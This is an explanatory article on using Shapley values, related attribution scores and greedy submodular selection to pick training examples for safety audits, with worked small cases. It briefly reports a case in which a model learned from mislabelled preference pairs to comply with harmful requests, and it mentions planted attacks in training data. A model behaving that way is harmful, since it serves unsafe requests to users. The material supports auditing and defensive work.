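# Shapley values for choosing training examples to audit, and how redundancy misleads a top-k ranking

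## Training-data audits and the sets of examples they look for

A training-data audit is a search through an AI model's training data for the examples responsible for something the model does. It is one use of data attribution, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring the influence of each piece of training data on a model's behaviour. Attribution methods typically give each example a single score. One of the best-known scores is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages what an example adds over all the orders in which the examples could join the training set. An auditor with time to check only k examples can take the k with the highest values. But near-copies of an example divide the credit for their shared effect, so this selection can leave out the examples that have the largest effect as a group.

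### Training examples, fine-tuning and retraining

A training example is one item that a model learns from. For a spam filter, it is an email labeled "spam" or "not spam". For a chatbot, it is often a prompt with a good answer, or a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. Training uses these examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the desired answers become more likely.

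Developers train language models in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining comes first, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), followed by two much shorter stages on selected material. In post-training, the developers fine-tune the model on example answers, tune it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference data), and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own. Fine-tuning means any further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Audits of unsafe behaviour have mostly dealt with fine-tuning and preference data, which contain thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples.

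Retraining here means taking the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tuning it again on an altered dataset. To test directly whether an example mattered, an auditor removes it, retrains, and measures the behaviour again.

### Why trace a behaviour to its data

Developers often discover what their data taught a model only after training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes such a case in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. During preference tuning, the model began to comply with certain harmful requests when they came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. The version from just before that stage refused the same prompts. The behaviour came from a dataset of 378,000 preference pairs, though nobody had planted it there. In the pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest, the answer labelled as better complied with a harmful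 request while the other refused. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes some offending pairs in which the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and the preferred answer accepts that premise.

According to Ai2's (2026) account of Goodfire's work, a developer in this position wants to know which examples caused the change and whether a correction would undo improvements elsewhere. A developer who traced the behaviour to specific examples could try to fix it by deleting them or correcting their labels.

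A precaution that takes less computation is to screen the data beforehand with a classifier, a model that recognises toxic or dangerous text. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, object that these classifiers work from a fixed list of harms and ignore how an example affects the model in training. Harmful data can also look harmless. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, worked with four fine-tuning datasets that make a model behave badly well outside their own subject. One of the four consists of mathematics answers, half of them with mistakes, and a toxicity filter would flag none of them.

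An audit requires access to the training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial language-model services do not disclose theirs. The auditors are therefore either the developer's own staff or outsiders who study fully open models.

### Why only k examples

The audit budget, k, is the number of training examples the auditor can inspect or remove. It is small when people have to read the examples. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe examples among 41,700 others, about one in 430. They ran a classifier over the whole set and had people check its shortlist of well under 200 examples, a number they call manageable.

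Language models can read far more examples than people can. Goodfire paid about $500 to have GPT-5-mini compare the toxicity of the two answers in all 378,000 pairs. But a person or language model reading an example learns only what it contains. Testing directly whether the trained model would have behaved differently without that example requires retraining, which is expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. About nine of those days went to post-training, including repeated runs to choose settings.

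Trying every possible set of k examples is infeasible even for a small dataset. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) estimates that evaluating them all would take roughly 200 days at a microsecond per set, and that sets of 11 would take four and a half years. Retraining a language model for each set would take far longer.

Deletion has a limit too, because the model may also have learned something useful from each deleted example, but that limit is often much higher. Goodfire's largest deletion removed 30,000 pairs, 8% of the dataset.

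### Utility, marginal contribution and top-k ranking

To compare sets of examples, an auditor needs a number for each set. Let N be the full training set of n examples, and let S be any subset of N. The utility v(S) is measured on a model trained only on S. Most of the literature uses some form of performance as the utility. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives accuracy as its example, and Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, use the negative of the model's expected error on new data, so that higher is better.

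The value v(S) can measure bad behaviour as well as good. Kowal and colleagues define attribution for any "behavior of interest" that one can calculate from the trained model. In a safety audit, the natural choice is the unsafe behaviour itself, so v(S) is the share of test prompts on which a model trained on S misbehaves. Goodfire measured its case in roughly this way, with 120 test prompts, 100 answers to each, and another language model to judge every answer.

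The meaning of a high Shapley value depends on the utility v. When v is accuracy, high-value examples are worth keeping and the ones to audit are at the bottom of the ranking, but when v is the rate of unsafe behaviour, the examples to audit are at the top.

By convention, the empty set has utility zero, so an auditor subtracts whatever misbehaviour the model already showed before fine-tuning. Because two training runs on the same data can produce different results by chance, v(S) is the average utility over runs. Patel and colleagues warn that a reliable estimate may take repeated retraining.

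The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S that does not contain it is the change in utility when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Suppose a model trained on S misbehaves on 12% of the test prompts, and a model trained on S plus i misbehaves on 15%. The marginal contribution of i to S is then 0.03. It could be larger or zero for a different S, so an example has a separate marginal contribution for each subset it can be added to.

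The leave-one-out value picks out one of them, the contribution to everything else in the training set:

v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

The leave-one-out value of example i is the drop in utility when the auditor deletes i from the full set and retrains. Computing it for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one with all the data and one for each deletion, which would be 378,001 runs for Goodfire's dataset. Influence functions avoid retraining by using gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters, to estimate the effect of a deletion. The Shapley value averages marginal contributions over subsets of every size, and computing it exactly takes even more computation.

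Whatever score auditors use, they usually turn it into a top-k ranking by sorting the examples and taking the k highest. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes this as common practice with Shapley values. The auditor computes the scores once and does not revise them as examples are added to the list, so if the top two examples are copies of each other, both stay on it.

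### To read, to remove or to flag

Whether that is a fault depends on how the auditor plans to use the k examples. Audits have at least three aims, and the best set for one can be poor for another.

One aim of an audit is to understand the misbehaviour by reading the examples that cause it. An auditor who has read one harmful answer learns little from its near-copies, so the best k examples to read are those that together represent every cause. In terms of utility, this is roughly the set T of at most k examples with the highest v(T), meaning the set that would reproduce the most misbehaviour if a developer trained on it alone. Choosing k examples to keep in order to reduce the compute needed for training is a problem of the same form, so results from that field apply here. For instance, *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) reports that the top k examples by a per-example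 score tend to come from a few clusters of the data. The set with the highest v(T) is an imperfect match for the set that represents every cause. Patel and colleagues note that training on a small set can differ in kind from training on a large one, so ten examples may fail to produce a behaviour on their own that they do produce as part of a larger set.

Another aim is to remove the behaviour. What counts here is the removal effect of a whole set S, the change in behaviour when the auditor deletes all of S and retrains:

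v(N) − v(N ∖ S)

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the set of at most k examples whose deletion changes a chosen quantity most. Someone reading the examples doesn't need to see the second of two near-copies, but a deletion that leaves the second copy in the training data may not change the quantity at all.

The remaining aim is to flag examples that are bad in themselves, such as wrong labels, planted attacks, or preference pairs that mark the harmful answer as preferred. Each example is judged on its own, so six copies of a bad example count as six bad examples. Success is measured by the share of flagged examples that are bad and the share of bad examples that are flagged. Per-example scores have a long record at this task. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang reversed the labels on a random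 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of influence and corrects any wrong label. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those the filter fitted worst.

Suppose a dataset contains a hundred near-copies of one harmful answer and a single harmful answer of another kind, and an audit can select only two examples. If the selected examples will be read, the best choice is one of the copies and the answer of the other kind. If they will be removed, only the answer of the other kind is worth selecting, because deleting two of the hundred copies has almost no effect. If the aim is to flag harmful examples, any two of the 101 will do.

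In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, two lists that were equally good at flagging unsafe examples differed in how much their deletion helped. One list had 100 suspects chosen by their attribution method, the other 100 chosen by the moderation model Llama-Guard-3-8B, and each contained 57 unsafe examples. They deleted each list in turn and retrained a Llama-3-8B model. The retrained model answered 5% of the unsafe test prompts harmfully without the attribution list and 50% without the Llama-Guard list, the same as with no deletion. The gap amounts to only nine of 20 prompts, and it may reflect differences in which unsafe examples the lists caught or which harmless ones they included. Deleting high scorers can also do little good. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) scored 25,000 examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained, and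 were surprised that this mostly failed.

### A nine-example case

These differences can be worked out exactly by hand in a small case. Suppose that nine examples in a fine-tuning set cause a model to misbehave and the other examples have no effect on the misbehavior. The auditor has collected test prompts on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves. The nine examples fall into three groups, each responsible for the misbehavior on a separate subset of those prompts.

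| Group | Number of examples | Share of test prompts on which the group causes misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 copies | 0.60 |
| B | 2 copies | 0.25 |
| C | 1 example | 0.15 |

Any one copy produces its group's whole share, and further copies add nothing. A and B are therefore duplicate groups: sets of identical or nearly identical examples, any one of which does most of the work of all (in this case, the whole of it). For any subset S of the nine, the utility is

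v(S) = 0.60 · a(S) + 0.25 · b(S) + 0.15 · c(S)

where a(S) is 1 if S contains at least one example from A and 0 if it contains none, and b(S) and c(S) do the same for B and C. A model trained on all nine has utility 1.00. A model trained on four copies from A together with C has utility 0.75, and so does a model trained on one copy from A together with C.

Patel and colleagues use a utility of the same form in their proofs. It comes from a simple learner that gives each new case the label of the nearest training example, so one example in the right place is enough and a second in the same place adds nothing. Language models are more complicated because repetition can strengthen what the model learns, near-copies differ in their details, and some examples may do harm only in combination with others. The nine-example case leaves out these effects and models only redundancy.

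## The Shapley value of a training example and how it is computed

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint effort when each participant's contribution depends on who else takes part. The rule applies to games in which every group of players could earn some payoff on its own. For training data, the players are the training examples, and the payoff of a group S is its utility v(S).

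### The formula and a three-example case

Suppose an auditor adds the n examples to an empty training set one at a time and retrains after each addition. The Shapley value of example i is its marginal contribution averaged over all n! orders in which this could happen:

φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of examples that come before i in the order. Many orders put the same set before i, so the formula can also run over subsets:

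φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ over all S ⊆ N ∖ {i} of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| that do not contain i. Each size from 0 to n − 1 has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the subsets of that size. The empty set therefore has the same weight as all the half-sized subsets combined.

Take a fine-tuning set with three examples, p, q and r. A model trained on p alone misbehaves on 30% of the test prompts, and one trained on q alone on 24%. Their effects overlap, so p and q together produce 42% and not 54%. Example r does nothing by itself but adds 6 percentage points whenever p is present. All three together produce 48%. The six possible orders give these marginal contributions:

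| Order | p adds | q adds | r adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| p, r, q | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| q, p, r | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| q, r, p | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| r, p, q | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| r, q, p | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The values of p and q each lose half of the 0.12 overlap, and p and r each get half of the 0.06 they produce jointly.

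### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies a short list of conditions, which most authors now state as four axioms.

Efficiency requires the values of all examples to add up to v(N). In the case above they add up to 0.48, so they account for all of the misbehaviour. Symmetry requires two examples to have equal values if they make the same marginal contribution to every subset containing neither, so exact copies always have the same value. The null-player axiom requires an example to have a value of zero if adding it to any subset changes nothing. An example that is useless in the full dataset can still have a positive value because it would matter in smaller datasets.

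Linearity means that when a utility is a sum or average of other utilities, an example's Shapley value is the same sum or average of its values under those utilities. The misbehaviour rate is an average over test prompts, so an auditor can compute an example's value for each prompt separately and average the results. The auditor can also use the per-prompt values to see which examples matter for a particular prompt.

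According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley himself stated three axioms. His version of efficiency applies to any group that includes every player who affects the payoff, so it implies the null-player condition.

### From dividing payments to scoring data

Two groups applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019, both to decide how to pay for data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, ask how to compensate 1,000 patients whose records train a model that predicts heart disease. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, where analysts would pay to train models on patients' records. The Shapley value is a rule for fair division, and dividing a payment requires efficiency, meaning that the shares add up to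 the sum paid. An auditor who only ranks examples doesn't need efficiency because, as Kwon and Zou (2021) point out in *Beta Shapley*, multiplying all values by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the order unchanged.

The obvious alternative to the Shapley value is the leave-one-out value, which is a single term of the subset formula. In the three-example case, the leave-one-out values are 0.24 for p, 0.12 for q and 0.06 for r. The value of q is lower than its Shapley value because p is always present and duplicates part of q's effect. The value of r is higher because p strengthens r's effect. The three values add up to 0.42, which leaves 0.06 of the misbehaviour unattributed.

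Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions for an equitable value: null player, symmetry and linearity. Leave-one-out satisfies all three and fails only efficiency, as follows from a theorem that Kwon and Zou state. Ghorbani and Zou are therefore wrong to reject leave-one-out for violating their conditions.

The better argument for the Shapley value over leave-one-out is practical. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the model so little that noise hides the effect. Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled some training examples and then searched for them by inspecting examples from the lowest value upwards. On all three models they tried, this took fewer inspections with Shapley values than with leave-one-out, which was about as good as checking at random on two of the three. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines how often a score has the wrong sign, so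 that a harmful example appears helpful or the reverse, when the rest of the dataset is a fresh sample. If contributions shrink as the dataset grows and are noisiest at full size, the paper's upper bound on this error rate is no higher for the Shapley value than for leave-one-out. Comparing upper bounds does not show which error rate is lower, but the paper's experiments also favoured the Shapley value.

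### Other weightings of subset size

Scores that satisfy the symmetry, linearity and null-player axioms are called semivalues, whether or not they also satisfy efficiency. Kwon and Zou show that every semivalue can be computed by averaging the marginal contributions of i within each subset size, then taking a weighted average over the sizes, with weights that add up to 1. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size.

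Kwon and Zou propose Beta Shapley, a family of values whose weights are set by two parameters. Most of its useful members give more weight to small subsets, which Kwon and Zou justify by the noise in contributions to larger ones. They took datasets of 200 examples, reversed the labels of 10%, and compared the contributions of correct and mislabelled examples at each subset size. The two groups differed clearly in small subsets, but their confidence bands overlapped on every dataset once subsets exceeded about 150 examples.

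The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Since most subsets contain about half of the examples, subsets of about that size get most of the total weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, among semivalues, this weighting has the largest safety margin against noise in the utilities, such as the differences between two training runs on the same data.

For the three-example case, these weightings give:

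| Score | Weight on subsets of size 0, 1, 2 | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Beta Shapley with parameters (2, 1) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal here only because the examples interact in pairs and never all three together. In general, an example's score depends on the weighting as well as the utility, as *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also points out. A weighting that favors small subsets tends to underrate examples like r, which have an effect only when combined with others.

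### Sampling random orders

Computing the exact Shapley value requires the utility of every subset, and 30 examples already have more than a billion subsets. The standard approach is to estimate the value by adding the examples one by one in a random order, recording how much each changes the utility, and averaging over many orders. The estimates are correct on average, but each order takes n training runs, where n is the number of examples.

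The number of orders needed can be very large. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) cites a bound on how many orders guarantee a given accuracy for all examples at once. For 1,000 examples whose contributions lie between 0 and 1, about 53,000 orders, or 53 million training runs, are enough to bring every error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. An error of 0.01 would still be too large, because by efficiency the average value of 1,000 examples is at most 0.001. The bound is a worst case, and in practice people stop once the averages settle.

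Ghorbani and Zou truncate each run through an ordering. The algorithm stops when the utility of the examples added so far comes within a set tolerance of v(N), and it records zero for the remaining examples. They report that this greatly reduces computation and introduces little bias. However, truncation misses later contributions that cancel each other out, such as a harmful example followed by one that offsets it. Their second shortcut trains the model in a single pass, with one gradient step per example, and uses the change in utility after each step as that example's contribution.

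Other estimators get more information from each training run. In the group-testing method of *Towards Efficient Data Valuation*, each run on a random subset helps estimate the differences in value between many pairs of examples, and the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to n rather than n². Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simple function to the measured utilities, compute its Shapley values exactly, and use the sampled runs to correct for the function's errors. With decision trees as this function, their error was as little as one eleventh that of order sampling. However, their tests attributed predictions to input features, where measuring a utility requires running the model once, not retraining it.

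Sampling has remained practical only for small problems. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that Ghorbani and Zou's methods could handle about 1,000 examples with simple models, but did not finish in reasonable time on larger datasets and deep networks.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

For one kind of model there is an exact formula that needs no sampling. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by a vote among the K most similar training examples. Jia and colleagues take as the utility the share of those K votes that go to the correct label. They sort the training examples from nearest (1) to farthest (n) and write c(i) = 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not. The values then follow one after another, starting from the farthest:

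φ(n) = c(n)/n

φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [c(i) − c(i + 1)]/K · min(K, i)/i

With K = 1 and three examples whose labels are correct, wrong and correct from nearest to farthest, the values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. They add up to 1, the utility of the full set. Leave-one-out would give the nearest example 1 and the other two 0, so it could not distinguish the wrong label from the farthest example's correct one. Because sorting is the slowest step, Jia and colleagues could value datasets of up to 10 million examples. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) later derived the Shapley formula for a utility that better reflects how nearest-neighbour classifiers perform, and the resulting values identified mislabelled data better on most datasets.

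These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but auditors usually care about some other model. Wu and colleagues use the classifier as a stand-in for that model, measuring similarity between embeddings, the numerical representations a pretrained network assigns to its inputs. This matched or beat slower methods on tasks such as finding wrong labels. Those were classification tasks, in which each example has one correct label, unlike a chatbot's answer.

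FreeShap, proposed by Wang, Lin and colleagues, stays closer to a language model. It replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts the label of a test case from the labels of training examples, weighted by their similarity to it. The empirical neural tangent kernel measures this similarity by comparing how the pretrained model's outputs for the two inputs depend on its parameters. FreeShap computes the kernel once for all pairs of examples. To "train" on a subset, it picks out the matching rows and columns and solves a system of linear equations. It samples random orders as before.

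FreeShap replaces fine-tuning with a calculation that uses the pretrained model's kernel. This works as long as fine-tuning would change the model only slightly, so that the kernel still describes it. FreeShap's utility is accuracy on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so an auditor studying harmful answers would first have to turn them into a classification problem.

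### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid both retraining and a substitute model by collecting the scores while the model trains. Training proceeds in steps. At step t the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient g(j) of each, and moves the parameters w by their sum times a small number η, the learning rate. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset S of the batch is the fall in the loss L on some validation text, had only the examples in S contributed to that step:

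u(S) = L(w) − L(w − η · Σ g(j) over j in S)

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. The formula's sign is reversed from the original so that a higher value means the example helps more. Because Shapley values are linear, the values from all the steps can be added into one score per example.

In Shapley values based on retraining, v(S) measures a model trained only on S. In the In-Run game, every step instead starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so the score of example i leaves out how the rest of the run would have gone without it. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the score describes the model a developer actually trained, whereas retraining averages over models that nobody will use. That is a fair point for explaining a particular run, but an auditor who wants to predict the effect of deleting examples and retraining has to treat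 the score as an approximation.

Computing even the one-step game exactly would mean trying all subsets of the batch, so the method approximates the change in loss. In the first-order version, the value of example i in one step is

η · g(val) · g(i)

the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, that of the validation text and that of the example. The value is large when both push the parameters in the same direction. This approximation is an additive utility: every example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the batch. Its Shapley value is simply that amount, and the averaging over subsets has no work left to do. The result equals TracIn-Ideal, an earlier gradient-based score that came with no reference to Shapley. Redundancy can enter only indirectly, as the model learns what a group of copies contains and their gradients shrink.

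The second-order version subtracts

(η²/2) · g(i)ᵀ H Σ g(j) over all j in the batch

where H describes how the validation loss curves around the current parameters. If two near-copies are in the same batch, this term lowers the value of both. Wang and colleagues write that similar copies anywhere in the training set reduce an example's value, but the sum runs only over the batch. Two copies in different batches do not affect each other through it. In a random pass through Goodfire's 378,000 preference pairs with batches of 128, two given examples would land in the same batch about once in 3,000 passes. The term also covers only pairs, so it cannot represent an effect that needs three examples at once.

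The first-order version of the method takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long. In a trial with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order formula estimated the change in loss per step to within 10% and the second-order formula to within 4%. About 16% of the texts in a well-known pretraining collection had negative values, and a model trained without those texts reached a given loss in about 25% fewer steps. The validation text has to exist before training starts, which is awkward when auditing a behaviour nobody expected, although copies of the model saved during training can partly make up for this.

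The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each update using past gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the same model many times with each algorithm and found almost no correlation (0.06) between the two sets of Shapley values. They report two different correlations between the plain formula's values and true contributions under Adam, 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. Their version for Adam treats the algorithm's memory of past gradients as fixed within each step. It reaches a correlation of 0.99 and keeps about 95% of normal training speed. It is also a first-order formula, so it has no term for interactions between examples.

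### First-Order In-Context Shapley

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a method designed for auditing fine-tuning and preference data that requires no training. For each record, the method finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. It shows the model one of these neighbours as a worked example and measures how much that raises or lowers the probability of the original record's answer or preference label. A neighbour that sharply lowers the probability may contradict the record.

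The players in the underlying game are the neighbours, and the utility v(S) is the log-probability of the recorded answer when the prompt includes the neighbours in S. The method computes only v({j}) − v(∅), what neighbour j adds to an empty prompt. Song and colleagues compared this with estimated Shapley values for the full in-context game on 200 records. The rank correlation averaged 0.66, close to the 0.73 between two halves of the Shapley estimate, and the method used a nineteenth of the computation. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values did not correlate with the in-context values. Like any score based on single examples, the shortcut misses redundancy, so two identical neighbours would each get full credit. An example may also affect a model differently in the prompt than in training.

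The method uses these measurements to compute two scores for each record. The first is the record's average effect on other records, which corresponds to a Shapley contribution. The second is the neighbours' average effect on the record, which measures how well the record fits in with them. Both scores are relative to the record's neighbourhood.

Scoring all 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, took 9.7 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Song and colleagues estimated that a gradient-based alternative would take 100 hours and that computing Shapley values by retraining would take at least 2,600. They flagged the 8,500 records with the most extreme scores for fit, paired each with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether a label was wrong. The model marked 32% of the flagged records as wrong,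 compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. The errors included pairs in which the human rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

The score that resembles a Shapley value did not help in this dataset. Records with the highest or lowest values were faulty about as often as random ones, so the success came from the score for fit. The Shapley-like score did better on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, where it selected pairs of similar answers with opposite ratings. The judge confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 of these pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs from the unflagged data.

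Correcting HH-RLHF had a small effect on the model. After Song and colleagues reversed or deleted the faulty pairs and retrained, the model agreed with the human labels on 68.96% of the test pairs, up from 68.45%. Deleting the flagged pairs without using the judge gave 68.79%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and no human checked the judge's decisions on the training data.

### Estimation error and what exact values leave out

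All of these methods except the exact nearest-neighbour formula estimate their values, and estimation gets harder as datasets grow. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that, under smoothness assumptions, the value of one data source among n typically shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n. An estimator's errors must shrink faster than that, or they will obscure the values. In the Goodfire case, efficiency implies that the 378,000 pairs have an average value of at most 0.0000026. Goodfire judged 12,000 answers per model, so one answer judged differently changes the measured rate by 0.00008, about 30 times that average.

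More computation can in principle reduce this error, but even exact Shapley values generally do not determine what a set of examples contributes together. Suppose the utility is additive, with p always contributing 0.27, q 0.18 and r 0.03. The Shapley values are the same as in the earlier three-example case, but p and r together produce 0.30 instead of 0.36, and p and q produce 0.45 instead of 0.42. An auditor who has only the three values cannot tell which case applies. With n examples there are n values but 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the values generally cannot determine the utility of a particular subset, such as a top-k selection.

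## Diminishing returns and greedy selection

A utility has diminishing returns if an example adds less to a larger training set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, the second of two near-copies adds little once the first is present. Greedy selection chooses one example at a time and remeasures all the remaining examples after each choice, whereas a top-k ranking scores them once. When the utility has diminishing returns, greedy selection provably comes close to the best set of k examples. But remeasuring takes a lot of computation, and the proof depends on diminishing returns, which real training does not always have.

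### Monotone and submodular utilities

A utility is monotone if adding examples never lowers it, so that v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S ⊆ T. It is submodular, the technical term for having diminishing returns, if

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

for every S ⊆ T and every example i outside T. An additive utility satisfies this with equality.

The standard example of a monotone submodular function is coverage. Each training example covers some of the test prompts, and v(S) is the share of prompts that at least one example in S covers. The nine-example case has this form. A copy from group A adds 0.60 to a set that has no other copy from the group, and nothing to a set that already has one. Adding examples to a set never removes a copy, so this gain can fall but never rise as the set grows.

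The three-example case with p, q and r is monotone but not submodular, because r adds nothing to the empty set and 0.06 to a set that contains p. Examples like p and r are complementary, meaning that they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

In an audit, the rate of unsafe behaviour may not be monotone either, because fine-tuning data usually includes good refusals, and adding those lowers the rate.

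### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Greedy selection starts from the empty set. At each step it measures what every remaining example would add to the set chosen so far, and takes the example that adds most, choosing at random between ties. After k steps it stops. In the nine-example case with k = 3, it runs as follows:

| Step | Each remaining copy in A adds | Each remaining copy in B adds | C adds | Choice | Utility so far |
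|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | a copy from A | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | a copy from B | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | C | 1.00 |

The three chosen examples represent every cause of the misbehaviour, so they are a good set to read. But deleting them would only reduce the misbehaviour rate from 1.00 to 0.85, because five copies from A and one from B would remain.

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that, for a monotone submodular utility v with v(∅) = 0, a greedily selected set of size k has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the utility of the best set of that size.

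The proof is short. Let O be the best set of k examples, S the greedy set after some number of steps, and g the most that any remaining example would add to S. Now add the members of O to S one at a time. By submodularity, each adds at most what it would add to S directly, which is at most g, so v(S ∪ O) ≤ v(S) + k·g. By monotonicity, v(O) ≤ v(S ∪ O). Together these give

g ≥ [v(O) − v(S)] / k

The next greedy step adds g and so closes at least 1/k of the gap between the greedy set and the best one. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee is somewhat better for small k, with at least 75% of the gap closed for two examples and 70% for three.

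Greedy selection can come close to this lower limit. Suppose examples Y and Z each cause misbehaviour on 48% of the test prompts, with no overlap. A third example, X, causes it on 50%, sharing half of those prompts with Y and the other half with Z. With k = 2, greedy selection takes X first. Adding either Y or Z then brings the total to only 73% of the test prompts, while Y and Z together would account for 96%. Greedy selection therefore achieves 76% of the best possible total, just above the guaranteed 75%.

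Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved that no method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every monotone submodular utility, unless the number of subsets it measures grows faster than any polynomial in n. But greedy selection rarely does as poorly as in the result above, and in practice its solutions are very close to the best, according to *Submodular Optimization* in the documentation for the data-selection library apricot.

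### The cost in training runs

Greedy selection measures n sets at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on, for a total of nk − k(k − 1)/2, or 24 in the nine-example case. If every measurement requires retraining the model, choosing 100 of Goodfire's 378,000 preference pairs would take about 38 million training runs, compared with 378,001 for leave-one-out values. An auditor can do the runs within a step in parallel, but must finish each step before starting the next.

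Lazy evaluation, which Michel Minoux published in 1978, skips many of the measurements. Under submodularity, an example's gain measured at an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now. The algorithm therefore sorts the examples by their most recent measurements and remeasures only the top one. If its new gain is at least as high as every other example's last measured gain, the algorithm selects it. Otherwise, the algorithm moves it down the list and remeasures the new top example.

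In the nine-example case, lazy evaluation takes 17 measurements instead of 24. The saving is modest because the five remaining copies from A still have their old figure of 0.60, so the algorithm has to measure them all again before it reaches group B. Lazy evaluation is also only guaranteed to match the full greedy search when the value function is submodular. The three-example case isn't, because the old figure for r is 0 but r adds 0.06 after p joins.

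Stochastic greedy, a variant from 2015, measures only a random sample of the remaining examples at each step. With samples of size (n/k)·ln(1/ε), it needs about n·ln(1/ε) measurements regardless of k, but its guarantee is lower by ε and holds only on average. For Goodfire's dataset and ε = 0.1, that is still 870,000 training runs.

### Facility location and other substitutes

Most practical uses of greedy selection avoid retraining by replacing v with a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. The most common is facility location:

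F(S) = Σ over all j in N of [max over i in S of s(i, j)]

The function s(i, j) is a non-negative similarity between two training examples, such as the similarity of their embeddings. An example's similarity to its closest match in S measures how well S represents it. F is monotone and submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies. *On Fine-Tuning Submodular Functions for Data Subset Selection* (Bhalerao, 2024) describes a version called CRAIG that compares gradients from the model's last layer. Two examples are then similar if they would change that layer's weights in similar directions, even if their texts look different.

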